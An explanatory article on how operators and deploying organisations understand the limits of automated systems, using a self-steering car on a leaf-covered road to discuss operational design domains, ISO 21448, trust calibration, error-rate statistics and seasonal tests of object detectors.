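# Human operators' awareness of the limits of automated systems

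## What a system's limits are and who needs to know them

A *limit* of an automated system is a condition or task in which it performs markedly worse than in its usual use, even though no part of it has broken. Lane-keeping software in cars, aircraft autopilots, programs that read medical scans, and chatbots all have limits. The people who use these systems, and the organisations that deploy them, often have only a rough idea of what the limits are. Much of the research on this lack of knowledge concerns cars, and most of the vocabulary comes from that research.

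A road covered in fallen leaves is a good worked example because it is ordinary, recurs every autumn, and damages nothing in the car.

### A car on a leaf-covered road

Suppose a car can steer itself within its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle in front. It has handled one wooded suburban road without trouble since June. In November, it rounds a bend onto a stretch covered in wet leaves.

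Lane-centring software searches camera images for painted lines and steers between them. According to *Projecting Lane Lines from Proxy High-Definition Maps for Automated Vehicle Perception* (Carow, Kadav and colleagues, 2023), leaves, shadows and snow can hide those lines completely, at which point on-board perception breaks down and a human has to take back control. The researchers did not test this with real leaves. They could not film their routes with the lines covered, so they drew road-coloured circles over the line pixels in clear footage, which almost guarantees that the software finds no lines. Real cover is patchier, and that may well be worse, because the software can still detect fragments of paint and fit a lane to them that does not exist.

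When the software can't detect the painted lines, the obvious substitute is the edge of the road. But leaves can cover both the asphalt and the verge, making them the same colour and texture, so the software may place the edge a metre off or fail to find it.

Leaves can also look like obstacles. A lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, detects a leaf in mid-air much as it detects anything else, and a pile of leaves at the kerb can be as tall as an object the vehicle should brake for. Software can filter out leaves to avoid needless braking, but too much filtering may also discard a small animal. Michigan State University's College of Engineering reports that blowing leaves can disrupt a vehicle's navigation, and attributes the trouble with changing seasons to training in clear weather. In response, a team there led by the engineer Hayder Radha recorded over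 100,000 frames of camera, lidar and radar data in East Lansing across four seasons.

Machine-learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. A model trained to recognize roads from summer footage has little relevant training for interpreting a brown, textured surface without edges, and its confidence score may not drop when it misinterprets one.

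A stored map can stop matching the world in a similar way. Some vehicles find their position by comparing sensor readings with a detailed map. In The Truth About Cars' *Michigan Testing Shows Fairly Innocuous Weather Baffles Self-driving Car Systems* (2018), Radha described roadside foliage as "an essential part of the map", so the car has little to match once the branches are bare. That was eight years ago, and newer maps may depend less on foliage. Maps can also help. Carow and colleagues stored the position of the lane lines and projected them onto the camera image, and the result lined up well on straight road. But where trees surrounded the car, and changes in foliage would also matter most, its satellite positioning dropped to a less precise mode and the projected lines drifted away from the real ones.

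The last limit is tyre grip. Ford engineers found that wet leaves can reduce grip as much as snow does, according to Autosprint's *Ford*. A following distance that suits dry asphalt is too short on wet leaves, even if the software detects the lane perfectly.

Any one of these can cause trouble. The car may sound an alarm and hand back the steering, or it may keep following a lane it has misidentified, with every dashboard light unchanged. A failure that the system gives no warning of is a *silent failure*, and a human has to notice it.

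### The people involved, and the conditions a system is for

Who needs to know a system's limits depends on the vehicle. The *operator* is the person who uses or supervises an automated system while it runs, such as a driver, pilot, clinician or remote assistant. The *implementer* is the organisation that decides where, when and for what purpose to use it.

SAE International, an engineering society, defines levels of driving automation in a document called J3016. In *partial automation* (Level 2), the system steers and controls speed while a human driver must watch the road and be ready to act. A *driverless system* (Level 4) drives in a defined set of conditions with no human driver on watch. If a system can't reliably handle a bend covered in leaves, a driver using partial automation needs to know that, because the driver is the last safeguard. A passenger in a driverless taxi can do nothing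 useful with the same knowledge. The company needs it instead, because it decides whether to run cars down that street that week.

In private cars, some of the implementer's judgement falls to the driver, who has far less information. The carmaker decides on which roads the software will engage, and the driver then decides whether to engage it on a particular road.

Driverless fleets also have remote assistants. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, quote the J3016 definition, under which a remote human gives information or advice when the automated driving system "encounters a situation it cannot manage". In the typical case they describe, the vehicle requests help. A vehicle that misidentifies its lane without detecting the error makes no request, so the assistant has no chance to help.

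J3016 defines a driving system's *operational design domain*, or ODD, as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These can include restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The entry *operational design domain* in an ISO transport vocabulary gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings are good.

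An ODD is a statement of design intent, so somebody or something has to check it against the actual road. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD's contents into stationary elements such as road type, transient ones such as weather and light, and moving ones such as pedestrians. Fallen leaves complicate this scheme because they are transient but hide road markings, which are stationary. Ünal and colleagues write that an automated driving system should refuse to engage, or promptly start a safe fallback, if it meets unmarked road where it cannot perform reliably. Under the University of York's guidance, *Defining the operating environment*, developers should likewise demonstrate that a vehicle detects when the conditions it was designed for no longer hold. Both recommendations are reasonable, but they assume the system's perception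 is good enough to recognise the conditions that degrade it.

### Unsafe with nothing broken

Car safety engineering long concentrated on malfunctions such as dead sensors, overheated chips and crashed programs, which the standard ISO 26262 covers. A lane-keeping camera can fail on a leafy road without any such malfunction, and every component would pass inspection afterwards.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this second source of danger. Safety of the intended functionality, usually shortened to SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", or shortcomings in what engineers specified or in what the technology can do. ISO gives as examples a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, one that performs poorly in varied environmental conditions, and behaviour that differs from what people expect.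 ISO says these matter particularly where machine learning is involved. The standard applies to automation Levels 1 to 5, and to remote operation and assistance where these can create hazards.

An insufficiency in a car can do no harm for years until a *triggering condition*, a feature of the surroundings, turns it into unsafe behaviour. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) quotes ISO's definition of the term as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" of a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. (The full definition also covers failures to prevent or catch foreseeable misuse.) *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise-control radar whose field of view is too narrow for curves. The car keeps its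 distance as intended until it reaches a curve, where it brakes too late and hits the vehicle ahead.

For the leafy road the chain runs like this:

1. The insufficiency: the steering depends on visible paint.
2. The triggering condition: leaves over the paint.
3. The hazardous behaviour: the car drifts across the centre line.
4. The harm: a collision, if somebody happens to be coming the other way.

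The last step matters when anyone reviews a car's record, because the same drift on an empty road injures nobody, and the driver may never learn that it happened.

The type of insufficiency also matters. Putze and colleagues imagine ice plates sliding off a truck. The car's sensors can only partly observe the load in front, which is a performance insufficiency, and its engineers specified an inadequate evasive manoeuvre, which is a specification insufficiency. Likewise, the camera may be unable to find paint covered by leaves, or the engineers may never have listed leaf cover as something the car must handle. Such an omission also affects the training data, because no one will require examples of leaf cover if no one has listed it. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses a similar omission, that of areas hidden from view that may contain a pedestrian, and concludes that the training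 set must contain labelled examples of such areas.

The framework has some gaps and unclear boundaries. Putze and colleagues point out that ISO never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several other definitions depend on it, and that a definition drawn from the standard's own diagrams would be circular. They propose defining harm first and basing the other terms on it. The boundary with ordinary faults is not always clear either. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classes dirt on a radar cover as an environmental matter for ISO 21448, but places a cracked lens that lets moisture condense partly under each standard. These problems matter to people who have to quantify risk, but they do little to undermine the basic idea.

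A safety analysis under ISO 26262, the older standard, can miss a hazard that an analysis under ISO 21448 identifies. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a Level 2 system that permits hands-off driving only when its perception software detects good lane boundaries and suitable road geometry. If the software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers take their hands off where they still need to steer. Under ISO 26262, the team gave this event the lowest rating, which carries no special safety requirements, because a Level 2 driver remains responsible for the vehicle. Under ISO 21448, they found a hazard that could cause severe injury. The analysis was done on paper and did not measure how often the error occurs. But the low rating depends heavily on drivers noticing the error in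 time, and whether they do is an empirical question.

ISO treats users' understanding of a function, "its behaviour and its limitations", as part of the safety case, and calls a proper understanding "essential to ensure safety". Its examples of what can go wrong include a Level 2 driver who is not paying attention and a driver who thinks a function is on when it is off.

### Outside the ODD, inside it, and untested

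People often run together three different things when they say that a system "can't handle" leaves.

A leaf-covered road may lie outside the system's operational design domain (ODD). If the maker requires good lane markings and leaves have buried them, the system was never meant to work there, and the mistake was to engage it or leave it on. Another possibility is that the road lies inside the ODD and the system fails anyway. The weather is fair, the road is of the right type, and the written conditions do not mention leaves, yet the car still wanders even though the operator has followed every instruction. A third possibility is that nobody has tested the system on such a road, so no one can say how the car will behave.

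These three categories describe different things. The ODD records what designers intended, failure concerns how the car performs, and testing concerns what anybody has found out. An untested condition can therefore fall within the ODD. J3016 also leaves some room at the ODD's boundary. Brettin and colleagues note that a system's brief use under suddenly "obscured lane lines" does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD. Fifty metres of leaves might therefore be outside the ODD on one reading and inside it on another, which gives a driver little guidance.

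ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas: known and not hazardous (Area 1), known and hazardous (Area 2), unknown and hazardous (Area 3), and unknown and not hazardous (Area 4). According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), developers must evaluate the known hazards and reduce them by changing the function, and they must use testing to show that the risk from unknown hazards is acceptably low. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not how dangerous they are, so one common hazard can pose more risk than a thousand rare ones.

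"Known" here means known to the developer. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft of the standard, notes that an insufficiency of specification may be known or unknown at a given point in a system's life. It can also be known to one party and unknown to another. A carmaker may have years ago classified leaf cover under Area 2, while a driver approaching that bend has never thought about it. For that driver, the hazard is effectively in Area 3. The standard's four areas do not separate what the developer knows from what the operator knows, although much of the evidence about operators concerns this difference.

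A hazard can be unknown even when every condition behind it is familiar. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes an unknown factor from an unknown combination of known factors. For example, engineers may have tested leaves, rain and low sun separately but never all at once. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent yield 45 pairs and 120 triples. Some conditions also tend to occur together, as leaf cover and rain do in autumn. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that ISO requires developers to allow for statistical dependence between a scenario and its triggering conditions. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 5% of trips meet leaf cover and 20% meet rain. If the two were independent, 1% of trips would meet both. If half of all trips with leaf cover also meet rain, the share is 2.5%.

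Developers can search for such cases in simulation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) runs a scenario and flags an Area 3 hazard if the vehicle breaks a safety constraint at any moment. It classes a scenario without a violation as known and safe. That seems too lenient, since a pass is only as reliable as the simulation of details such as leaves. ISO also requires developers to plan, before release, how they will monitor vehicles in the field. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that records of unexpected driver takeovers are useful for this monitoring.

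### Knowing about leaves and noticing them

Suppose the driver knows from the manual or a neighbour that leaves are a problem. This *advance knowledge* may not help during a given drive. The driver also needs *recognition*, which means noticing while driving that this road is one of the bad cases.

Drivers who know a system's limit can easily fail to notice when they have reached it. People find a lane from kerbs, tree trunks, parked cars and memory, so a road can look drivable to someone who has not noticed that leaves have covered the paint. The leaves build up over days. Drivers also can't see how much cover a system can handle, and the amount differs from car to car. US DOT reports that in tests on snow, a rough stand-in for leaves, one vehicle stopped detecting the lane line under a very small amount. A driver who has read that "covered markings" cause trouble still has to judge whether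 there is too much cover for their car, which at 60 km/h crosses fifty metres of leaves in three seconds.

A driver can also recognize a problem without advance knowledge of it. Someone who has never heard of the problem may feel the wheel twitch, see the car edge towards a ditch, and take over. This can be enough, but the recognition comes late and depends on a failure that the driver can see or feel. A company that runs a fleet may have the advance knowledge but not the recognition. For example, it may know that leaves on the road degrade its cars' performance but not know which streets have leaves on them this morning.

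Some knowledge of a system's limits is easier to use while driving than other knowledge, probably because of the driver's *mental model*, a person's own picture of what a system can do, what it cannot do, and why. A driver who understands that the car follows painted lane markings can work out that leaves, snow, worn markings and fresh resurfacing are all a problem, whereas a memorised rule such as "do not use in snow or fog" doesn't cover leaves. Even that understanding is incomplete, since it doesn't help the driver predict problems with false obstacles or grip.

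An operator who understands a system's limits can still trust its display too much. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, summarising earlier work, describes *automation bias* as the tendency to defer to a system's output even when contrary evidence is available. For example, a driver who knows the system's limits may see no lane lines through the windscreen but still trust the dashboard, which shows two crisp ones.

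### Trust that changes with the road

Whether drivers act on what they know and notice depends partly on trust. The standard account is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research about trust between people and between people and machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that somebody or something else will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. The review distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. A driver can distrust automated steering and still leave it on because they are tired or taking over seems like too much effort.

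*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust falls short of what the system can do and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. More trust is neither better nor worse in itself, and a warning that frightens drivers off a system on clear roads deprives them of its help.

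Calibration alone is too coarse a measure for the leafy road, and Lee and See add two finer ones. *Resolution* is how precisely trust separates different levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability barely changes the driver's trust. *Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. If a system holds its lane on nearly every dry trip but on only half of its trips over leaves, a driver whose trust stays near the yearly average will trust it slightly too little in July and far too much in November. The same driver would look well calibrated on a questionnaire about the car in general.

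Lee and See report several studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability and other people's changed relatively little. A trusting disposition does not appear to explain the difference. In one 1993 experiment they describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances. A single surprising result is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that sceptical drivers are safer.

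Trust can also differ between parts of a system, which Lee and See call *functional specificity*. Where wet leaves cover the lane lines under trees, a driver might stop relying on the automated steering but leave cruise control on because it doesn't need the lines. Cruise control does need tire grip, however, which wet leaves also reduce.

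## Why an error cannot be judged without knowing the conditions

Drivers can calibrate their trust in a system only if they have some idea of how often it errs. The obvious measure, errors per mile, depends on where and when the driving took place as well as on the system.

### The error rate as a weighted average

Divide all driving into conditions, such as clear road and leaf-covered road. Let pᵢ be the share of driving in condition i, and eᵢ the error rate in that condition. The overall error rate E is then

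E = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

For a given version of the software, the e terms describe the system, while the p terms depend on the season, the route and the driver's habits.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a car makes one lane-keeping error per 10,000 km on clear roads and one per 100 km on leaves. One owner drives mostly on motorways and covers 0.1% of the distance on leaves. Another lives at the end of a wooded lane and, in November, covers 20% of the distance on leaves. Over 10,000 km at those shares, they can expect the following:

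| Share on leaves | Errors on clear road | Errors on leaves | Overall rate | Chance that an error came from leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.1 | one per 9,100 km | 9% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 20 | one per 480 km | 96% |

The second owner's car errs about 19 times as often, although it is the same model with the same software.

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which here means dividing the errors expected on leaves by all the errors expected:

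P(leaves | error) = (p for leaves × e for leaves) / E

If the first owner reports an error and the dealer knows nothing about the road, the dealer's best guess is that the road was clear, even though an error is a hundred times as likely per kilometre on a leaf-covered road. If the second owner reports one, the dealer should guess that the road was covered in leaves.

Comparisons between software versions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an update halves both error rates and arrives in early November, just as the share of driving on leaves rises from 0.1% to 20%. The overall rate still rises from one error per 9,100 km to one per 960 km, so the owner will probably conclude that the update made the car worse.

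Shares of errors can mislead too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes, points out that a crash type makes up a smaller share of crashes if its rate falls by more than the total. Likewise, an error type's share can grow because other errors have become rarer. If leaves accounted for 10% of a fleet's errors last year and 40% this year, the system may have improved on clear roads without getting worse at handling leaves.

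A real fleet's overall crash rate also depends on how its miles are divided among cities. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, counted 648 crashes in four cities that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported to US regulators between June 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate was 5.59 per million miles, but it ranged from 2.90 in Phoenix to 10.15 in Austin. If Waymo had driven equal distances in all four cities at the same city rates, the overall rate would have been 6.8. The city rates are rough because Jang had to split the mileage according to each city's share of Waymo's cumulative total. This probably assigns too few miles to Austin, the newest of the four, and so overstates its rate.

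Some cities are harder for every driver, so part of the difference between cities may have little to do with the software. Comparing the cars with human drivers in the same places should remove that part, but large differences remain. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall. The figure was 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats dividing by miles as only a first step, since a valid comparison also has to account for geography, road type, operating conditions and operational design domain (ODD).

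Matching conditions one at a time isn't enough either, because their effects don't simply add up. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) ran driving models in a simulator and changed the scene, season, weather, time of day and nearby road users, alone and in combination. Changing from rural to urban roads cut performance by 31% on average, and so did changing from day to night. Both changes together cut it by 29%, perhaps because street lighting helps at night. But changing from spring to summer and from day to night together cut it by 81%.

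The exact figures deserve little weight, because the averages pool different models. The 81% must come from models trained on spring footage, which did worse in unfamiliar conditions than models trained on summer or winter footage. Still, someone who knows the error rates on dry leaves and in rain can't calculate the rate on wet leaves, so each condition in the formula has to be a whole combination, such as leaves in rain.

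### What a clean record shows

If a car's automated system makes one error per 100 km of leaf-covered road, a driver who covers 30 km of such road in an autumn has a 74% chance of seeing no error (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). Many of the drivers who see none will think that their car can handle leaves.

The *rule of three* is a quick way to interpret such a record. If n trials produce no errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n. If each kilometre is a trial with error rate e, the chance of n clean kilometres is (1 − e)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when e is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At any higher rate, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming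 zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of keyhole operations.

After 30 km on leaves without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/30, or one error per 10 km, which is ten times the rate in the example. To rule out a rate of one per 100 km, the driver would need 300 km on leaves without an error. Because 0.1% of all driving is on leaves, that would take 300,000 km of driving in total, which is more than many cars ever cover.

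Drivers are more likely to think of their whole record. If the 30 km on leaves are part of 10,000 km without an error, the driver can put the overall error rate below one per 3,300 km for that mixture of roads. That limit doesn't apply to the leaves alone, where n is still 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule to subgroups of patients in the same way. If n is zero, the rule gives no upper limit. Auto Service World reports that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period that IIHS studied, so the absence of freeway crashes was not evidence that they were safe on freeways.

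Even the 30 km may be weaker evidence than they seem. The rule treats each kilometre as a separate trial, but sixty passes over the same 500 metres of leafy lane mostly test one place. The rule also assumes that the driver notices every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports zero events, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a driver notices only half of the car's drifts, 30 km without a noticed drift is only as much evidence as 15 km in which the driver would have noticed every one.

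Using an upper limit as a conservative best guess can also backfire in later calculations, according to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022), which recommends combining the data with prior knowledge. Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that leaves make no difference (one error per 10,000 km) and that they cause one error per 100 km. After 30 km without an error, the probability of the higher error rate falls from 50% to 43%. After 300 km, it falls to 5%. A driver who knows that the car steers by painted lines might start at 90%, and 30 km without an error would lower that only to 87%. In this example, knowing how the system works changes the estimate far more than an autumn's experience with it.

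Fleets have a much larger n, but the events to be ruled out are also much rarer. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving. Companies have since driven about that far. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 271 million driverless miles for Waymo alone. But if 0.1% of those miles were on leaves, that would be only 271,000 miles. Even with no deaths in that distance, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that the fatality rate on leaves was below about one per 90,000 miles, a limit roughly a thousand times the US rate.

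Ordinary lane-keeping errors are common enough for a fleet to measure. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating an error rate to within 20% takes about 96 errors. At one error per 100 km, that means driving 9,600 km on leaf-covered roads. A company's fleet could cover that distance in one autumn, but a private driver never will.

### Five explanations of a single error

When the car does drift out of its lane, there are at least five possible explanations, and each calls for a different repair.

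| Explanation | Evidence for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Broken part | The car also errs on clear roads; an inspection finds damage or a logged fault | Replace the part |
| Known limit | Sound cars of the same model err there too, and the maker's tests or manual mention the condition | Inform operators, restrict use there, or improve the function |
| Unknown limit | Sound cars err there too, but no document mentions the condition | Test the condition, record it, and search for similar ones |
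| Use outside the ODD | The road or weather at the time did not meet the written conditions | Stop the system from engaging there, or make the boundary clearer |
| Operator lapse | The operator had the information and the time to act, and did not | Better training, alerts or monitoring of attention |

The likelihood that an error comes from a broken part depends heavily on the road. Suppose (again, the figures are invented) that one car in 1,000 has a misaligned camera, which causes an error every 10 km on any surface. If a car drawn at random makes an error on a clear road, the chance that its camera is misaligned is 50%. If the error happens on leaves, the chance is only 1%, because sound cars make errors there so often. A workshop that doesn't ask about the road will treat the two reports alike. In November it will replace many good cameras, and the owners will wrongly believe that the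 problem with leaves is fixed.

Replaying the original sensor recordings through the software is a better test than driving the suspect car on a clear road and a sound car of the same model, with the same software, over the leaves. The replay reproduces the same leaves in the same light. On the road, at one error per 100 km, a sound car will almost always cross a short stretch without error, so a single pass is weak evidence. Kalra and Paddock describe a related practice among developers, who analyse each takeover by a test driver to assess what the car would have done otherwise. This analysis can also show that there was no error, since a nervous driver may take over from a car that was driving correctly.

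Inspecting the car cannot show whether a limit was known, because the car behaves the same way in either case. The evidence is in test reports, manuals and earlier complaints, and it determines who has to do what. If the maker knew that leaves could hide the lane markings but the driver did not, the failure was one of communication, and engineers have nothing to discover. If nobody knew, a better manual could not have helped, and other conditions that hide the markings may have been overlooked too.

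The explanations also overlap. A driver may be looking at a phone when the car, already outside its ODD, reaches a limit that its maker has known about for years. Calling this an operator lapse would be accurate, but if the inquiry stops there, the next driver could face the same limit. The label is also unfair unless the driver could have recognised the condition in time. Investigators of actual crashes face the same overlap, and their recordings may be incomplete.

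### Correcting for a change in conditions

An organisation that knows how its mixture of conditions has changed can correct its overall error rate by weighting the old error rate for each condition by that condition's new share. This is difficult on real roads because nobody has a complete list of conditions or their shares.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, a study from Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, avoid the need for a list. Their method, published in August 2026, has four steps:

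1. A neural network compresses each short driving scene into 64 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers.
2. The researchers train a classifier to predict which of two periods a scene comes from. Accuracy near 50% means that it has found no difference between the two mixtures.
3. If the difference is moderate, they locate the groups of scenes that are more common in one period and reweight them. A group that makes up 2% of the old period and 3% of the new one counts one and a half times.
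4. They recalculate the old period's error rate with those weights and compare it with the rate in the new period.

The team kept the software version fixed and measured uncomfortable driving rather than crashes. On three consecutive days, with about 90,000 scenes each, the share of uncomfortable scenes was 1.10%, 1.15% and 1.18%. Using the first day's rate to estimate the second and third days' rates gave relative errors of 4.21% and 6.49%, which reweighting reduced to 0.63% and 0.97%. In a separate three-week test on scenes in which another vehicle cut in, the errors after reweighting were 0.96% and 0.50%. The weeks differed in easily recognised ways, such as more U-turns on the test route, more large vehicles cutting in, or temporary roadworks.

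The reasoning behind the method is sound, but these daily figures are too noisy to show how well it works. A rate of 1.1% in 90,000 scenes is about 1,000 events a day, and a count of that size varies by around 3% by chance alone, so chance could explain the gap between the first two days. The corrected figures are also closer to their targets than even a perfect correction would usually bring them, so some of the agreement is probably luck.

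A correction from summer to autumn would be much harder than one from week to week. If 100,000 km of summer driving included 0.1% on leaves and were reweighted to an autumn with 20%, every leaf-covered kilometre would count 200 times. At the invented rates, the summer data should contain one error on leaves, but could easily contain none or two. The corrected rate would be one error per 12,500 km with no leaf errors, per 480 km with one, and per 245 km with two. Lu and colleagues cap the weights to limit such swings, but this leaves some of the bias in. If the summer data contain no leaves at all, reweighting cannot correct for them.

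The method can also miss a change in conditions. The network receives the positions and speeds of vehicles and features of the road, but no camera images. Two drives in the same traffic, one over clean asphalt and one over leaves, would look alike unless the leaves changed how somebody drove. Lu and colleagues assume that their 64 numbers preserve whatever matters to the outcome, but that assumption would probably fail for leaves over paint. Their method also makes no local correction when two mixtures differ too much, which the team defines as a classifier accuracy above about 60%. The classifier reached 66.5% between regions and 53.3% between weeks in the same region.

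### Dividing conditions without end

"Leaf-covered road" includes many different conditions. The leaves may be wet or dry, thinly scattered or thickly matted, and the drive may be at dusk or noon. Each further division leaves fewer kilometres in each class, until a class contains only one drive. If nobody can judge an error without knowing its conditions, and the conditions can always be divided further, then it seems that nobody can judge an error at all.

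Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek describes how the probability of an event can change depending on how one classifies it. He argues that all the main interpretations of probability face a version of the problem, although it is usually thought to affect only the view that probabilities are frequencies.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic answer in 1949. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* quotes his rule to use the narrowest class for which one can compile suitable statistics. So a driver who has data on leaves, but none on wet leaves at dusk, should use the figure for leaves. The rule gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither is narrower, as when a company has one error rate for leaves and another for rain. Reichenbach advised collecting data on the overlap in such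 cases, which a company with a test fleet can do but someone already driving in the rain cannot.

More data will not settle the matter completely. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) notes that no one can verify with finite data that a probability holds up under every possible way of dividing the data. The paper is more optimistic about making many predictions at once, where statistical methods can keep the problem small overall without solving it for an individual case. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". If a probability is a model's prediction rather than a unique fact about an event, two models can give different probabilities without contradiction. A driver still has to decide which probability to act on.

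It makes sense to stop dividing conditions when a further division would not change what anyone does. A driver who switches off automated steering whenever leaves cover the road thickly has no use for separate error rates for oak and maple. Divisions that the operator can't recognise from the driver's seat are also of little use to the operator, though an engineer may want them. Knowing why the system fails can justify merging classes as well as splitting them. If it fails because the paint is hidden, kilometres driven on snow and on worn markings are some evidence about leaves, so there is more data to use.

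Statisticians can also use data from other classes without treating them as identical. Jang does this for Waymo's four cities with a method that insurers have long used. Each city's estimate is a weighted average of its own crash rate and the overall rate, with more weight on its own rate the more miles it has. Phoenix's own rate, based on 47 million miles, gets a weight of 0.46. Austin's, based on 7 million, gets 0.12, which lowers the city's estimate from 10.15 crashes per million miles to 6.12. In a test that left out each city in turn, Jang's models that allowed for differences between cities predicted the missing city far better than a single shared rate did.

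This kind of pooling pulls the estimate for a rare condition towards the average most strongly when data are scarce. That corrects for bad luck in the record, but it understates the risk if the condition really is dangerous. Leaf-covered roads would be a small class with a high error rate, so pooling them with ordinary driving would make them look safer than they are. It would be better to pool each condition mainly with similar ones. Jang tried this by measuring how alike the cities' roads, populations and crash histories were, but four cities were too few to show any gain. A simulation suggested that about twelve would be needed.

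The model's predictions were very imprecise for cities where Waymo had no usable record. Its 95% interval for Miami ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range. Its middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver were all near one crash per million miles, well below the rate in any of the four cities with data, so an insurer would be unwise to rely on them.

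## Tests of the machines: how performance changes with season, weather and place

To measure how much worse a system performs on leaves, in snow or at night, researchers have to keep the software the same and change the conditions. Doing this on real roads takes a year of recording, so many use simulators instead.

### One route in four seasons

A fair comparison of seasons requires driving the same streets in each one. A Michigan State University team drove a converted Chevrolet Bolt around fixed routes throughout the year and published the recordings in *MSU-4S* (Kent, Alyaqoub and colleagues, 2024). The usual route was an 11.2 km loop that took in woodland, a busy main road, an industrial area and a crowded centre. A longer version added a residential area to capture large piles of leaves and cars parked along narrow streets. The team labelled conditions including autumn foliage and fallen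 leaves.

Kent and colleagues used the recordings to test object detectors, programs that draw boxes around things such as vehicles, pedestrians and signs. The usual score for a detector is its *average precision*, which researchers calculate in four steps:

1. The detector draws boxes on each image and gives each box a confidence score.
2. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with a box that a person drew around the same object. The overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover. A common minimum is 0.5.
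3. For any cut-off in confidence, *precision* is the share of the remaining boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real objects that have a correct box. Lowering the cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision.
4. Average precision is the average of precision over all levels of recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

When there are several types of object, researchers average the scores again across the types. False boxes lower the score as well as missed objects, so a score of 40 doesn't mean that the detector finds 40% of the objects.

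The team trained the same camera detector separately on four sets of images and tested each version on all four:

| Trained on | Tested on spring rain | Tested on clear summer | Tested on clear autumn | Tested on winter snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring rain | 40.2 | 29.1 | 26.9 | 29.8 |
| Clear summer | 34.7 | 40.3 | 31.1 | 26.9 |
| Clear autumn | 33.2 | 32.1 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
| Winter snow | 37.9 | 32.0 | 28.0 | 47.3 |

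The summer version lost 9.2 points in autumn (23% of its score) and 13.4 in snow (33%). Weather and light were similar in the summer and autumn images, so the coloured foliage is a likely cause of the autumn loss, although the traffic will have differed too.

Autumn was also the hardest season for detectors trained in another season. The other three versions lost an average of 13.9 points in autumn, compared with 11.2 in summer, 10.2 in snow and 7.1 in spring rain. A driver would probably not guess this, since the autumn images show clear weather and people find it harder to drive in snow.

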